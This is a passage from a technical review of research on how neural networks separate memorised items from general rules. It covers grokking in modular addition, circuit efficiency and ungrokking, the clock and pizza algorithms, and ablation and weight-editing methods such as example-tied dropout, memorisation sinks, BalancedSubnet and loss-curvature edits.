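Pruning the low-ratio neurons had almost no effect on the ordinary training pairs, which the network can also answer using the rule. If Doshi and colleagues had used only ordinary pairs as their familiar items, the differential effect would have been close to zero, and the low-ratio neurons would have looked irrelevant. The same pruning gives a large negative effect when the familiar items are the corrupted pairs, which, like words such as "pint", are exceptions to a rule.

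The separation is unusually clean for two other reasons. Random answers have no pattern, so no partial rule can help with them, whereas real exceptions often resemble regular cases ("pint" is irregular only in its vowel). The researchers also knew what the rule's weights should look like. These advantages may not carry over to noisy labels in language-like tasks. Doshi and colleagues found that even for images of handwritten digits, the features that generalise were harder to quantify, and left that analysis for future work.

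The two groups of neurons were less independent than the table might suggest, because both affected the output for corrupted pairs. The rule and the memory led to different answers for these pairs, and the logits had a peak at each. The network gave the corrupted answer only when the memory's peak was higher. With moderate weight decay, the peaks were of similar height and the network reproduced only some of the corrupted answers. Pruning the high-ratio neurons from that network made it reproduce more of them, because the rule no longer competed with the memory. With stronger weight decay, few low-ratio neurons remained and the network gave the correct sum even for pairs whose training answer was wrong. Its accuracy was about 65% on the training data and 100% on held-out pairs.

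In networks with little or no weight decay, the low-ratio neurons also helped to cancel unwanted terms that the high-ratio neurons produce along with the answer. This cancellation had little effect on accuracy, which depends only on which logit is largest, but it did affect the loss. "Memorising neurons" is therefore a fair description based on the accuracy results, but an incomplete account of what those neurons compute.

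### What circuit efficiency predicts

Doshi and colleagues could adjust the balance between rule and memory by changing the weight decay. Varma and colleagues propose a theory to explain what sets this balance. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces larger logits for the same parameter norm, a measure of the total size of its weights. Once a network gets every training item right, it can still lower its loss by making the correct logits larger, but weight decay penalises large weights. Training therefore shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit.

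A memory has to store something extra for every new training item, so it should become less efficient as the dataset grows. A rule already covers the new items, so its efficiency should not change. The two should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. The network should grok when the dataset is well above that size and only memorise when it is well below.

Varma and colleagues drew four predictions from this and tested them mainly on addition modulo 113.

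The first claim tested was the one about efficiency. Training on completely random answers produced networks with only a memory, while training on large datasets produced networks with only the rule. A check on the second group confirmed that over 95% of the output came from the rule's waves. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit, but the generalising ones did not. Results varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones.

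The second and third predictions concerned a new phenomenon, which they named ungrokking. If a network that has already grokked continues training on only a small part of its data, the memory becomes the more efficient circuit again, so the network should lose the rule. Held-out accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. As predicted, the collapse set in sharply below a certain dataset size, which did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Most of the nine other tasks gave similar results. This is impressive evidence, since few people would have expected a network to lose a perfect rule when nothing in its remaining data contradicted it.

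The evidence was weaker for the fourth prediction, that a network trained on a set near the critical size might get only some held-out pairs right. Varma and colleagues called this state semi-grokking, and their theory allows it but does not require it. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least 6 ended up in this state. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the 6 would have done the same with more training.

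Varma and colleagues also point out weaknesses in their theory. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70% held-out accuracy, but a network that had already grokked ended up at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. The critical dataset size therefore depends on the network's history, and they call the concept oversimplified. The theory also relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues reported a delay of a million updates without any. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits to some extent, which is plausible but speculative.

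The theory can help in choosing which networks to ablate. As the dataset grew, the rule's share of the correct logit rose relative to the memory's by a factor of about a million. A network trained on far more than the critical number of pairs should therefore have hardly any memory left to ablate, and the differential effect should be near zero. A network trained on close to the critical number should have plenty of both rule and memory.

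Varma and colleagues estimated the rule's contribution without such an ablation, by measuring how much of the logits lay along the rule's waves. They counted everything else as memory, because nobody had worked out the memorising algorithm. But on ordinary training pairs the memory and the rule give the same answer, so part of the memory's output lies along those waves too. The method therefore tends to overstate the rule and understate the memory, as they acknowledge. Excluded loss probably has a milder version of the same problem.

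### The clock and the pizza

Even if an ablation has separated a network's rule from its memory beyond reasonable doubt, the rule could still be one of several. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with every attention weight fixed at the same value. Both reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles, but they added in different ways.

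The network with ordinary attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. It adds the two angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines, and attention makes this easy. The other network used a method they call the pizza, which averages the two points on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 3 average to a point on the line between 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock. So do 6 and 10, whose sum is also 4 on a clock. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the average lies on, like choosing a slice of pizza. This needs only absolute values, which MLP neurons can easily produce.

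Averages work badly for numbers on opposite sides. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The logit formulas for one circle reflect this:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite points on the circle. The network compensates by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

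A familiar versus held-out test would not distinguish between the two networks. Removing the circles would destroy the rule in either network and make it fail on held-out pairs, while any memorised answers could survive. The result would support the claim that these parts carry a rule that covers new pairs, but not show whether they add angles or average points.

Zhong and colleagues needed other measurements to distinguish the pizza network from the clock network. To measure how much the correct logit depends on the difference between the two numbers, they divided the typical spread of correct logits among pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs. This ratio, which is lower when the dependence is stronger, was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. They also measured whether a small change to the first number's vector affects the logits in the same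 way as a small change to the second's. The similarity was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

A more selective ablation also distinguished the two networks. Keeping only one circle in the pizza network reduced its accuracy to 32.8%, with the errors concentrated at particular differences between a and b, where the network got every pair wrong. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. As with Berko's plurals, an average over all the held-out items would have hidden this pattern.

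A formula can also fit fairly well when the network uses a different method. For single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the logits, but the clock formula still accounted for about 75%. A researcher who had only thought of the clock might well have accepted it as a reasonable approximation. Many networks used neither method. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular arrangements by the researchers' criterion, and the others had lines or more complicated curves.

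### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has complicated both halves of this picture, the difference between the rules and the switch from memory to rule.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. Suppose a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder rules out most candidates, and together they leave only 10.

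A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version. A neuron with a given frequency responds to a set of numbers close together on that frequency's dial. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the correct answer is the only one that every frequency supports. They assume that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, and they checked this assumption in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in their own trained networks fitted a logarithmic curve closely. This helps to explain why Nanda and colleagues found so few frequencies.

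The clock and pizza algorithms differ in what the layers multiply or average. If they still narrow down the answer in the same way, then whether two networks have "the same mechanism" depends on how much detail the claim includes. Ablating the key frequencies tests, at most, the less detailed claim about how the network narrows down the answer.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) study what happens before held-out accuracy jumps. They divide a network into an encoder, which turns the input into a final list of activations, and a readout, the last layer of weights, which turns those activations into logits. In modular addition and two other tasks, the encoder improved gradually well before the jump. The readout changed faster and fitted the training items before the encoder's output was good enough to support new ones. They also re-examined an earlier report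 of grokking on handwritten digits and concluded that it was an artefact of an unusual training set-up, which had first damaged the encoder's output and left the readout poorly matched to it. A late rise in held-out accuracy alone therefore doesn't establish that a network has switched from memorising items to using a rule.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* gives a clear example of the lag. In 20 networks for addition modulo 31, held-out accuracy rose from zero to over 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%. The researchers also fitted a fresh readout to the hidden activations at each stage, using only the training pairs. This readout reached 90% on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own readout did.

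During those 3,000 updates, the hidden neurons already carried the information needed for a rule, but the network still got many held-out pairs wrong. Ablating the neurons would have had little effect on held-out accuracy at first because it was already so low, and a researcher might have concluded that the neurons played no part in generalising. A fairer test of a claim about the hidden neurons would be to fit a new readout before the ablation and measure the drop in its held-out accuracy.

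## Can memorised items be removed while performance on new items survives?

Doshi and colleagues could identify memorising neurons by their weights because they knew that the rule for modular addition consists of waves. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) uses an importance score to divide the neurons of similar networks into the same two groups. Nobody knows what a general rule for recognising cats or continuing English sentences looks like in the weights. For image classifiers and language models, researchers have therefore either trained the network to store memorised items in neurons chosen beforehand, or searched for those items after training with a cue that doesn't require knowing the algorithm.

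In both cases, removing the memories should give a large negative differential effect. But many of these methods search for an edit with exactly this effect, so finding one shows that a selective edit exists. The edit supports a claim about the mechanism only if it also has effects that the search was not designed to find.

### Searching for memories in image classifiers

Many researchers used to think that image classifiers memorise unusual examples in their last few layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* by giving 10% of the training images a random wrong label. A cat labelled "truck" is the same sort of exception as "pint" or a corrupted sum. The networks learned nearly all the wrong labels.

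The researchers had saved a copy of the network after every pass through the data, so they could restore a single layer of the finished network to an earlier state. Until about the 30th pass, the network gave fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels. Restoring the last layers to that stage had little effect, though it should have erased most of the memories if those layers held them. The layers that mattered differed between architectures, and they also mattered for correctly labelled images.

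In a second test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only correctly labelled images, leaving the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the reset layer had not been retrained on them. The other layers must therefore have contained enough information to produce those labels. Maini and colleagues point out that the opposite result would have been ambiguous, because the retrained layer might have learned a different solution. If a particular late layer stored the wrong labels, resetting it should have removed them, but in these experiments it mostly did not.

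Maini and colleagues then tested individual neurons on 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images. For each image, they used gradients to find the neuron that mattered most to that image and least to a random batch of others. They set that neuron to zero and repeated the search until the network's answer changed. In convolutional layers, they removed a whole channel, a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. They had to remove an average of 5.1 neurons to change the answer for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were spread across several layers, which were roughly the same for both kinds of image.

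Maini and colleagues conclude that a few scattered neurons hold each memory. That may be right, but the difference between 5.1 and 15.7 has another possible explanation. A cat labelled "truck" still looks like a cat, so most of the network probably supports the answer "cat", and slight damage to whatever supports "truck" can switch the output to "cat". A correctly labelled cat has no such competing answer. Doshi and colleagues saw this kind of competition in modular addition. The neuron search therefore shows that small, selective edits exist, but it is weaker evidence that the removed neurons stored the label.

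### Choosing the memory neurons before training

Maini and colleagues also devised example-tied dropout, a training method meant to confine memorised information to neurons chosen in advance. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons during training. Example-tied dropout keeps a fixed share of each layer's neurons on at all times and assigns each training image a small set of the others, which are on only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the image-specific neurons.

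| Accuracy before → after removal | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

For the mislabelled images, "accuracy" means how often the network gives the wrong label it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy fell by 96.2 points while test accuracy rose by 3.4, so the differential effect was −99.6 points. Each dataset has ten classes, so random guessing would match the wrong label about 10% of the time. The rate of 3.1% is lower than that, which suggests that the network usually reverted to the true class.

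Accuracy on correctly labelled photographs fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Maini and colleagues found that most of the photographs the network now got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. A network would be most likely to need to memorise such photographs, and nobody had designed the method to single them out. In comparison networks with ordinary dropout or a similar share of weights missing, accuracy on the mislabelled photographs stayed above 99%.

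This is a real test of a claim about mechanism, because the researchers specified the memory neurons before training began. But they built the network to have such neurons, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary training separates memories in the same way.

Example-tied dropout also worked badly outside image classification. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, trained small transformers on number sequences that follow a rule, but altered some of them, so that 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11. They then gave the network the regular beginning and checked whether it continued with the altered ending. In one set of networks, ordinary training led to memorised endings 35% of the time and 97% accuracy on new sequences. Example-tied dropout eliminated the memorised endings, but accuracy on new sequences was only 42%. Small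 language models trained with this method never learned to predict ordinary text.

### Memorising stories while learning to write them

Unlike a wrong label, which has nothing to do with the rule it breaks, a memorised story is mostly ordinary English. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, suspected that this would make the story harder to remove. They trained a language model on 20,000 simple children's stories that it saw once and 100 that it saw 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two standard methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text, and removed those neurons.

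With both methods, removing memorised natural text harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than removing memorised random text did. The contrast was clearest for integrated gradients, which removed the random strings very effectively but not the natural stories. The comparison is unusually fair because the repeated stories came from the same collection as the new ones.

The result counts against the claim that these neurons only store the repeated stories, but a separate store could still exist that the two methods missed. Ghosal and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect overlap. In a simplified linear model, they prove that gradient descent converges to a solution that reuses the general features for the memory rather than keeping the two apart, because reuse requires smaller weights.

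Separating memorisation from general ability during training was also difficult. Ghosal and colleagues first let repeated stories change only one group of neurons, the memory neurons, and new stories change only the other, the general neurons. The model learned more slowly and ended up worse at predicting new stories, since the general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated ones. Removing the memory neurons made its predictions worse still, and the damage grew as training continued. The memory neurons had been active while the general neurons learned, so the general neurons had come to depend on them. A group of neurons can therefore be the only one changed by memorised items and still be necessary for new items.

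Their solution, called memorisation sinks, trains a shared group of neurons on every story. In the small experiments, 70% of the neurons in each MLP were shared and the other 30% formed a pool. A label attached to each story determined which 30% of the pool was active, so a repeated story always used the same set. Shared neurons tend to lose the details of a story between repetitions, because training on other stories changes their weights. The pool neurons assigned to a story are active less often and so lose less. Over many repetitions, the details should collect there, while patterns common to many stories collect in the shared neurons. The active pool neurons vary from story to story, so the shared neurons should also depend less on any particular pool neurons.

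Removing the whole pool raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about two-thirds of the loss for a model that had not memorised them. The model still predicted new stories about as well as one with ordinary training. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens, mostly general web text with a small share of stories. After ordinary training, the loss on repeated stories was around 200 times lower than on new ones. Memorisation sinks closed at least half of that gap without worsening predictions on new stories.

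Closing half the gap leaves a lot of memorisation. For example, if the loss were 2 on new stories and 0.01 on repeated ones, closing half the gap would raise the loss on repeated stories to about 1. The model would then typically give the correct next token a probability of 37% in a repeated story, compared with 14% in a new one.

Like example-tied dropout, memorisation sinks test a claim about neurons chosen in advance. The evidence that removing these neurons is harmless to performance on new stories is less direct, because Ghosal and colleagues compared the model without them to a different model with ordinary training, which does not measure how much one network gets worse after an ablation. The method also needs consistent labels. It still worked when up to 10% of the labels changed between repetitions, but was much less effective at 50%.

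### Training a mask to remove recitation

Sakarvadia and colleagues developed BalancedSubnet, a method for removing memorised sequences from a trained model. It learns a mask that marks each weight to keep or delete. One part of its training objective rewards deletions that stop the model reciting a given set of memorised sequences, and another penalises deletions that damage the model's predictions on other text.

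The penalty makes a big difference. In another experiment with number sequences, the researchers trained the network to repeat one fixed number after a trigger number. A mask trained without the penalty reduced this behaviour from 99.5% to 1.1% but lowered accuracy on new sequences from 97.0% to 61.6%. BalancedSubnet eliminated the behaviour and kept accuracy at 96.8%. The memory and the rule were therefore separable, although the damage done by the first mask could have suggested otherwise.

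BalancedSubnet also worked on Pythia, a family of language models whose training data is public. In the version with 6.9 billion parameters, it cut recitation of known memorised sequences from 89.3% to 6.5%. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 19.5 to 22.7. (A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.)

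These results show that a selective edit is possible. They are weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the mask was trained to produce this selectivity. The evidence would be stronger if the same deletions also removed a kind of memorised text the mask had never trained on. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire later ran that test as part of a comparison with their own method.

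### Loss curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a property of the weights that would identify memorisation without a list of memorised items. Their method starts from the loss landscape, which assigns a loss to every possible setting of the weights. A direction in this landscape is a way of changing many weights at once. The landscape is sharply curved in a direction if a small change in that direction raises the loss substantially, and flat if it barely affects the loss.

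Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, since slightly changing the relevant weights destroys the memory. Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over a large sample of text, and on that measure memories should lie in flatter directions, because each one affects few examples. In an invented case with 1,000 examples, suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised passage and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every example. The first direction's average curvature is 0.1 and the second's is 1, so the direction that matters to the memorised passage is ten times flatter on average.

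Measuring every curvature exactly is impractical in a large model. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, so a table of how each pair jointly affects the loss would have a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two tables of a million entries each. For a weight matrix W, the edit has four steps.

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens from its training mixture. Record the activations a that enter W and the gradients g at its output, which measure how the loss would change if each output changed.
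2. Average these into two matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ], where E means the average over tokens.
3. Find the main directions (eigenvectors) of each matrix. Direction vⱼ of A has strength μⱼ, and direction uᵢ of G has strength λᵢ. Each pair defines one component of W, which reads from vⱼ and writes to uᵢ. The amount of this component in W is Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ.
4. Sort the components by curvature, keep the highest until they make up a chosen share of the total, set the remaining amounts to zero and rebuild W.

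None of these steps requires knowing which passages the model has memorised. Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked which components responded to memorised text in OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter language model with public training data. At one late layer, activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23% stronger for memorised text than for other text. Along the most curved tenth, they were 26% stronger for the other text. These differences are independent evidence, since a selective edit could have worked without them.

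### New to the researcher, familiar to the model

Merullo and colleagues edited MLP weights in three late layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature. They collected 1,000 passages from Dolma, the model's training data, that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. They used half of these to train BalancedSubnet and to choose the settings for the curvature edit, and tested both methods on the other half. A second test set contained 512 historical quotes that neither method had used and whose last eight tokens the model could supply exactly.

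| Edit | Dolma passages recited | Quotes recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The quotes were new to the researchers' procedure, but the model had almost certainly seen them many times in training, or it could not have finished them. Like the Dolma passages, they are therefore familiar items outside the discovery set, not held-out items. The gap between 60.0% and 16.1% shows that the curvature edit transferred much better to other memorised text, but not how either edit affects text the model never saw.

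In the Dolma column, BalancedSubnet's 6.0% is for passages that its mask was not trained on, so the mask had found more than the weights specific to 500 particular passages. The mask worked on new web documents but largely failed when the distribution shifted to short quotes. It would therefore be wrong to claim that the deleted weights are where OLMo-2 stores memorised text in general.

For held-out text, the main evidence is perplexity, which the curvature edit raised by 20%, a noticeable increase but slightly smaller than BalancedSubnet's. In the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, perplexity was instead higher after the curvature edit (26.53) than after BalancedSubnet (25.41). Perplexity and recitation are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful differential effect. Recitation is also undefined for new text, because the model has no stored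 continuation to reproduce. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring loss on both repeated and new stories.

A singular value decomposition ranks the components of a weight matrix by size, without using any data. In the larger model, removing the small components worked almost as well as removing the flat ones (last row of the table), so the language results for that model don't show that curvature in particular distinguishes memorisation. The curvature edit did better in the smaller model, where 28% of the memorised quotes remained, compared with 40% after the edit based on singular values.

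The editing steps needed no labels, but Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the layers and thresholds by testing which settings worked on known memorised passages. The method as a whole is therefore not label-free. This doesn't undermine the result for the quotes, which played no part in the choice.

A model that fails to recite a memorised text has not necessarily lost it. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) stress-tested unlearning methods in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* and found that memorised text often remained. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test on edited models by varying the position of the prompt. This raised the average length of exactly matching text from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit, and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet.

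### A cleaner test with images

Merullo and colleagues also trained an image transformer with 86 million parameters on a dataset in which 10% of the images had random labels. For this network, they could use the same measure for memorised and new items. The curvature edit reduced how often the network gave the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised accuracy on held-out images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The drops are therefore 78.1 points on the randomly labelled images and −4.7 points on held-out images, a differential effect of −82.8 points.

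The edited network also gave the true class for 66.5% of the images with random labels, up from 10.5% before the edit. General damage would not cause this increase, which fits the claim that the network had learned features that could classify these images correctly, but the memorised labels had been overriding them. With singular values, accuracy on the true classes was 58.9%, and held-out accuracy rose by less than a percentage point.

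This is the best evidence for the mechanism claim in the work by Merullo and colleagues, because the theory specifies which components to remove and the effects go beyond suppressing the random labels. A double dissociation would also require an edit that removes the components used for new images and leaves the random labels in place, as pruning the wave-like neurons did for a time in modular addition.

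*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) examines when this separation appears. The researchers computed each layer's curvature exactly in a smaller image classifier, using the Fisher information matrix that K-FAC approximates. In one experiment, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. Keeping only the 45 most curved directions in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on both training and new photographs, but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on training photographs, new photographs and noise images rose together as they kept more directions, so no cutoff separated the three groups.

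The separation was more fragile for photographs with wrong labels. It appeared in a late layer when Bernstein and colleagues calculated curvature from correctly labelled photographs only, and it weakened when they included the mislabelled ones. When they edited the whole network, the separation broke down if they included the mislabelled photographs. To exclude the memorised items, a researcher must already know which they are. In the first layer, mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed to sharp and flat directions in a constant ratio, which doesn't fit a simple division into shared sharp directions and private flat ones.

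Bernstein and colleagues also came close to a familiar versus held-out test for whole tasks. They trained small transformers on prompts containing pairs of x and y related by a hidden formula, which the network had to infer. When training used a limited set of formulas, the networks first got better at new formulas, then got worse as they memorised the training ones. Removing the flat directions from the MLP in the second block lowered performance on familiar formulas and recovered about half of what the networks had lost on new ones since their best point in training. The same edit to the attention layer in that block only hurt performance. This contrast makes general damage an unlikely explanation and supports a claim about this MLP in particular, but the researchers warn that the pattern may change in larger models.

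### From logic to arithmetic

If the flat directions in a language model held only memorised passages, removing them should have little effect on other tasks. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited OLMo-2 on a range of benchmarks.

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from stored facts | 74–86% |
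| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The losses were quite specific. On a set of school word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, which required adding 20, 80 and 160 sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, word for word, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", but fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic. Both tasks require applying exact rules in order, so a general weakness in following rules would not explain the difference.

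Merullo and colleagues also found that activity along flat and curved directions roughly matched this ordering. Inputs from arithmetic tasks activated directions similar to those activated by memorised text, while inputs from tasks that kept their accuracy did not. This supports the claim that some tasks depend more than others on the removed components.

Curvature can't show what the low-curvature directions do for arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues accept that the model may have memorised many small sums, or may have a real method for adding that uses narrow, precise directions. Curvature measures how much a direction matters across a sample of text, so even a perfectly general rule for addition would look flat if few passages in the sample required any addition. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, describes the low-curvature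 directions as holding memorised content "and other rarely-used patterns".

The results for facts also suggest that rarity matters. The edit hardly changed knowledge of common relationships, such as a country's largest city, while accuracy on a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original. A model has to store both kinds of fact, but they differed in how often the names appeared together in training data. The researchers had only an approximate ranking of that frequency, taken from an earlier model.

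It is also unclear whether the arithmetic problems count as "new items", because the story about the sheep may never have appeared in the training data, but the sum 20 + 80 surely did. To distinguish memorised sums from a rule, a researcher would need problems whose sums are absent from the training data at every step, matched in difficulty with familiar ones. If the edit harmed the familiar sums but not the absent ones, memorised answers would be the better explanation. If it harmed both equally, the model would probably be using the removed directions to calculate. The benchmark results therefore show that the edit affects some tasks more than others, but not that it separates memory from rules.

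### Bypassing attention

Recitation also drops when researchers disable attention and leave the MLPs unchanged. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) disabled attention in one transformer block at a time. They made each token attend only to itself, so the block could no longer bring in information from earlier tokens. Replacing the attention output with zeros had made the models produce gibberish, an example of the problem with zero ablation that McGrath and colleagues describe.

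One study tested six models, with between 1.3 and 12 billion parameters, on 15,000 memorised passages for each of two model families. Bypassing attention in early blocks ruined both recitation and performance on standard benchmarks. Bypassing it in later blocks often cut recitation sharply with little effect on the benchmarks. In the smallest model, this was true of roughly the last quarter of its 24 blocks. Larger models kept more of their recitation after losing any single block's attention. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* addresses the same question by pruning individual attention heads that appear redundant.

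 It appeared in 2026 and reports that such pruning suppresses verbatim recitation.

Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper blocks is primarily responsible for memorisation, and that many blocks contribute almost exclusively to it. Their evidence does not support such a strong claim, because small errors can ruin exact recitation. If a model gets each token right 98% of the time, independently, it will get 32 in a row right only 52% of the time, while its score on a multiple-choice benchmark would hardly change. Menta and colleagues also measured how many individual tokens matched, which reduces this problem, but recitation and the benchmarks could still rely on the same mechanism, with recitation demanding more of it. The reverse pattern, in which bypassing a block spares recitation and harms benchmark performance, would help to exclude this explanation. Damage to the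 early blocks did not produce that pattern, since recitation collapsed there too.

On their benchmarks, performance fell more on tasks that test language understanding than on those they classed as reasoning, so the later blocks' attention has some use beyond recitation. Attention may also carry the opening words of a passage to a memory stored elsewhere, perhaps in the MLPs that Merullo and colleagues edited, in which case bypassing it would stop the recitation without removing the memory. The experiment shows that recitation depends on attention in some later blocks and that bypassing it is a selective edit, but it doesn't show where the text is stored.

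## What if memorised and new items depend on the same components?

A network may not store memorised items separately from the computation it uses for new ones. It might produce memorised answers by adjusting that computation, or answer new items by comparing them with memorised ones. In either case, predictions that assume a separate rule and memory would fail.

### Wrong answers that depend on correct reasoning

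In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two tasks and gave wrong answers for 5% of the training examples. One task was adding two four-digit numbers, with 40,000 training sums. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the matching digit of the true sum, so correct addition could not help the network produce the wrong answer.

The other task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The network trained on 6,400 of the 8,000 questions, and also on the separate facts that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. To answer a held-out question, the network has to work out the person in the middle, Drew, whom the researchers call the bridge entity. It doesn't need Drew for a training question with a wrong answer, because it could store the wrong name.

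Both networks ended up nearly perfect on held-out items while giving the wrong answers they had trained on for the mislabelled items. But the addition network first learned the correct sums for the mislabelled items, getting nearly 100% of them right by update 4,000 although it had never trained on those answers. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after update 5,000, which is the reverse of grokking, where memorisation comes first.

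Many of the correct answers could still be recovered from inside the network. Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the network's last step to an earlier layer to show what answer it would give from there. They examined the first digit of each sum because the network usually completes the sum correctly once it has that digit right. One layer before the end, the digit was correct for about 50% of the wrongly labelled sums and matched the memorised answer for about 10%. At the final layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. A model with 500 million parameters, trained from scratch on the same task, showed a similar switch. In the question task, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to read information from activations) recovered the correct final name for over 30% of wrongly labelled questions, compared with 5% by chance.

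A network can compute something without using it, so these measurements don't show that the memory depends on the rule. Du and colleagues therefore extracted circuits for held-out items and for wrongly labelled ones, at faithfulness levels from 90% to 99%. The circuits overlapped substantially, and the circuit for held-out items was often a subset of the circuit for wrongly labelled ones. Even so, the same components could carry different information for the two kinds of item.

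Removing the bridge entity is a more direct test. Working on one layer at a time, the researchers trained linear probes to identify this intermediate person, deleted the directions the probes relied on, and repeated this until a probe's accuracy fell below 10%. As expected, the deletions lowered the probability the network gave to correct answers on held-out questions. They also substantially lowered the probability of the memorised wrong answers, especially at layer 2, though the drop was smaller than for held-out questions.

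If a network's memory is separate from a rule, disabling the rule should leave the memory intact. Wrongly labelled items test this better than ordinary familiar items, whose answers the network might compute instead of recall. The rule leads to a different name from the wrong label, so the network can't be using it to produce that label. Suppose ablating the rule lowered accuracy by 70 points on held-out questions and 40 on wrongly labelled ones (invented numbers, since the paper shows the sizes only in a graph). The differential effect would be +30, which has the sign expected if the memory were separate, but the 40-point drop would show that the memory was not independent of the rule.

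In the modular addition networks of Doshi and colleagues, by contrast, removing the neurons that implemented the rule could make the network reproduce more of its corrupted answers. Those networks had a single hidden layer, so the memorising neurons could not take input from the rule's neurons. The networks in *Reason to Rote* had four or eight layers and learned the rule first, so memorisation could build on the rule. This probably explains at least part of the difference.

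The bridge experiment's controls have a weakness, because in each one the researchers deleted only a single direction, either a random one or the average direction of the bridge entities. In the main experiment, they may have deleted as many as 60 of the 256 dimensions, since a probe that distinguishes twenty people can rely on up to twenty directions and they ran up to three rounds. Some of the damage to memorised answers could therefore come from deleting more directions. Deleting an equal number of random directions would be a fairer control.

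### Selective effects without a separate store

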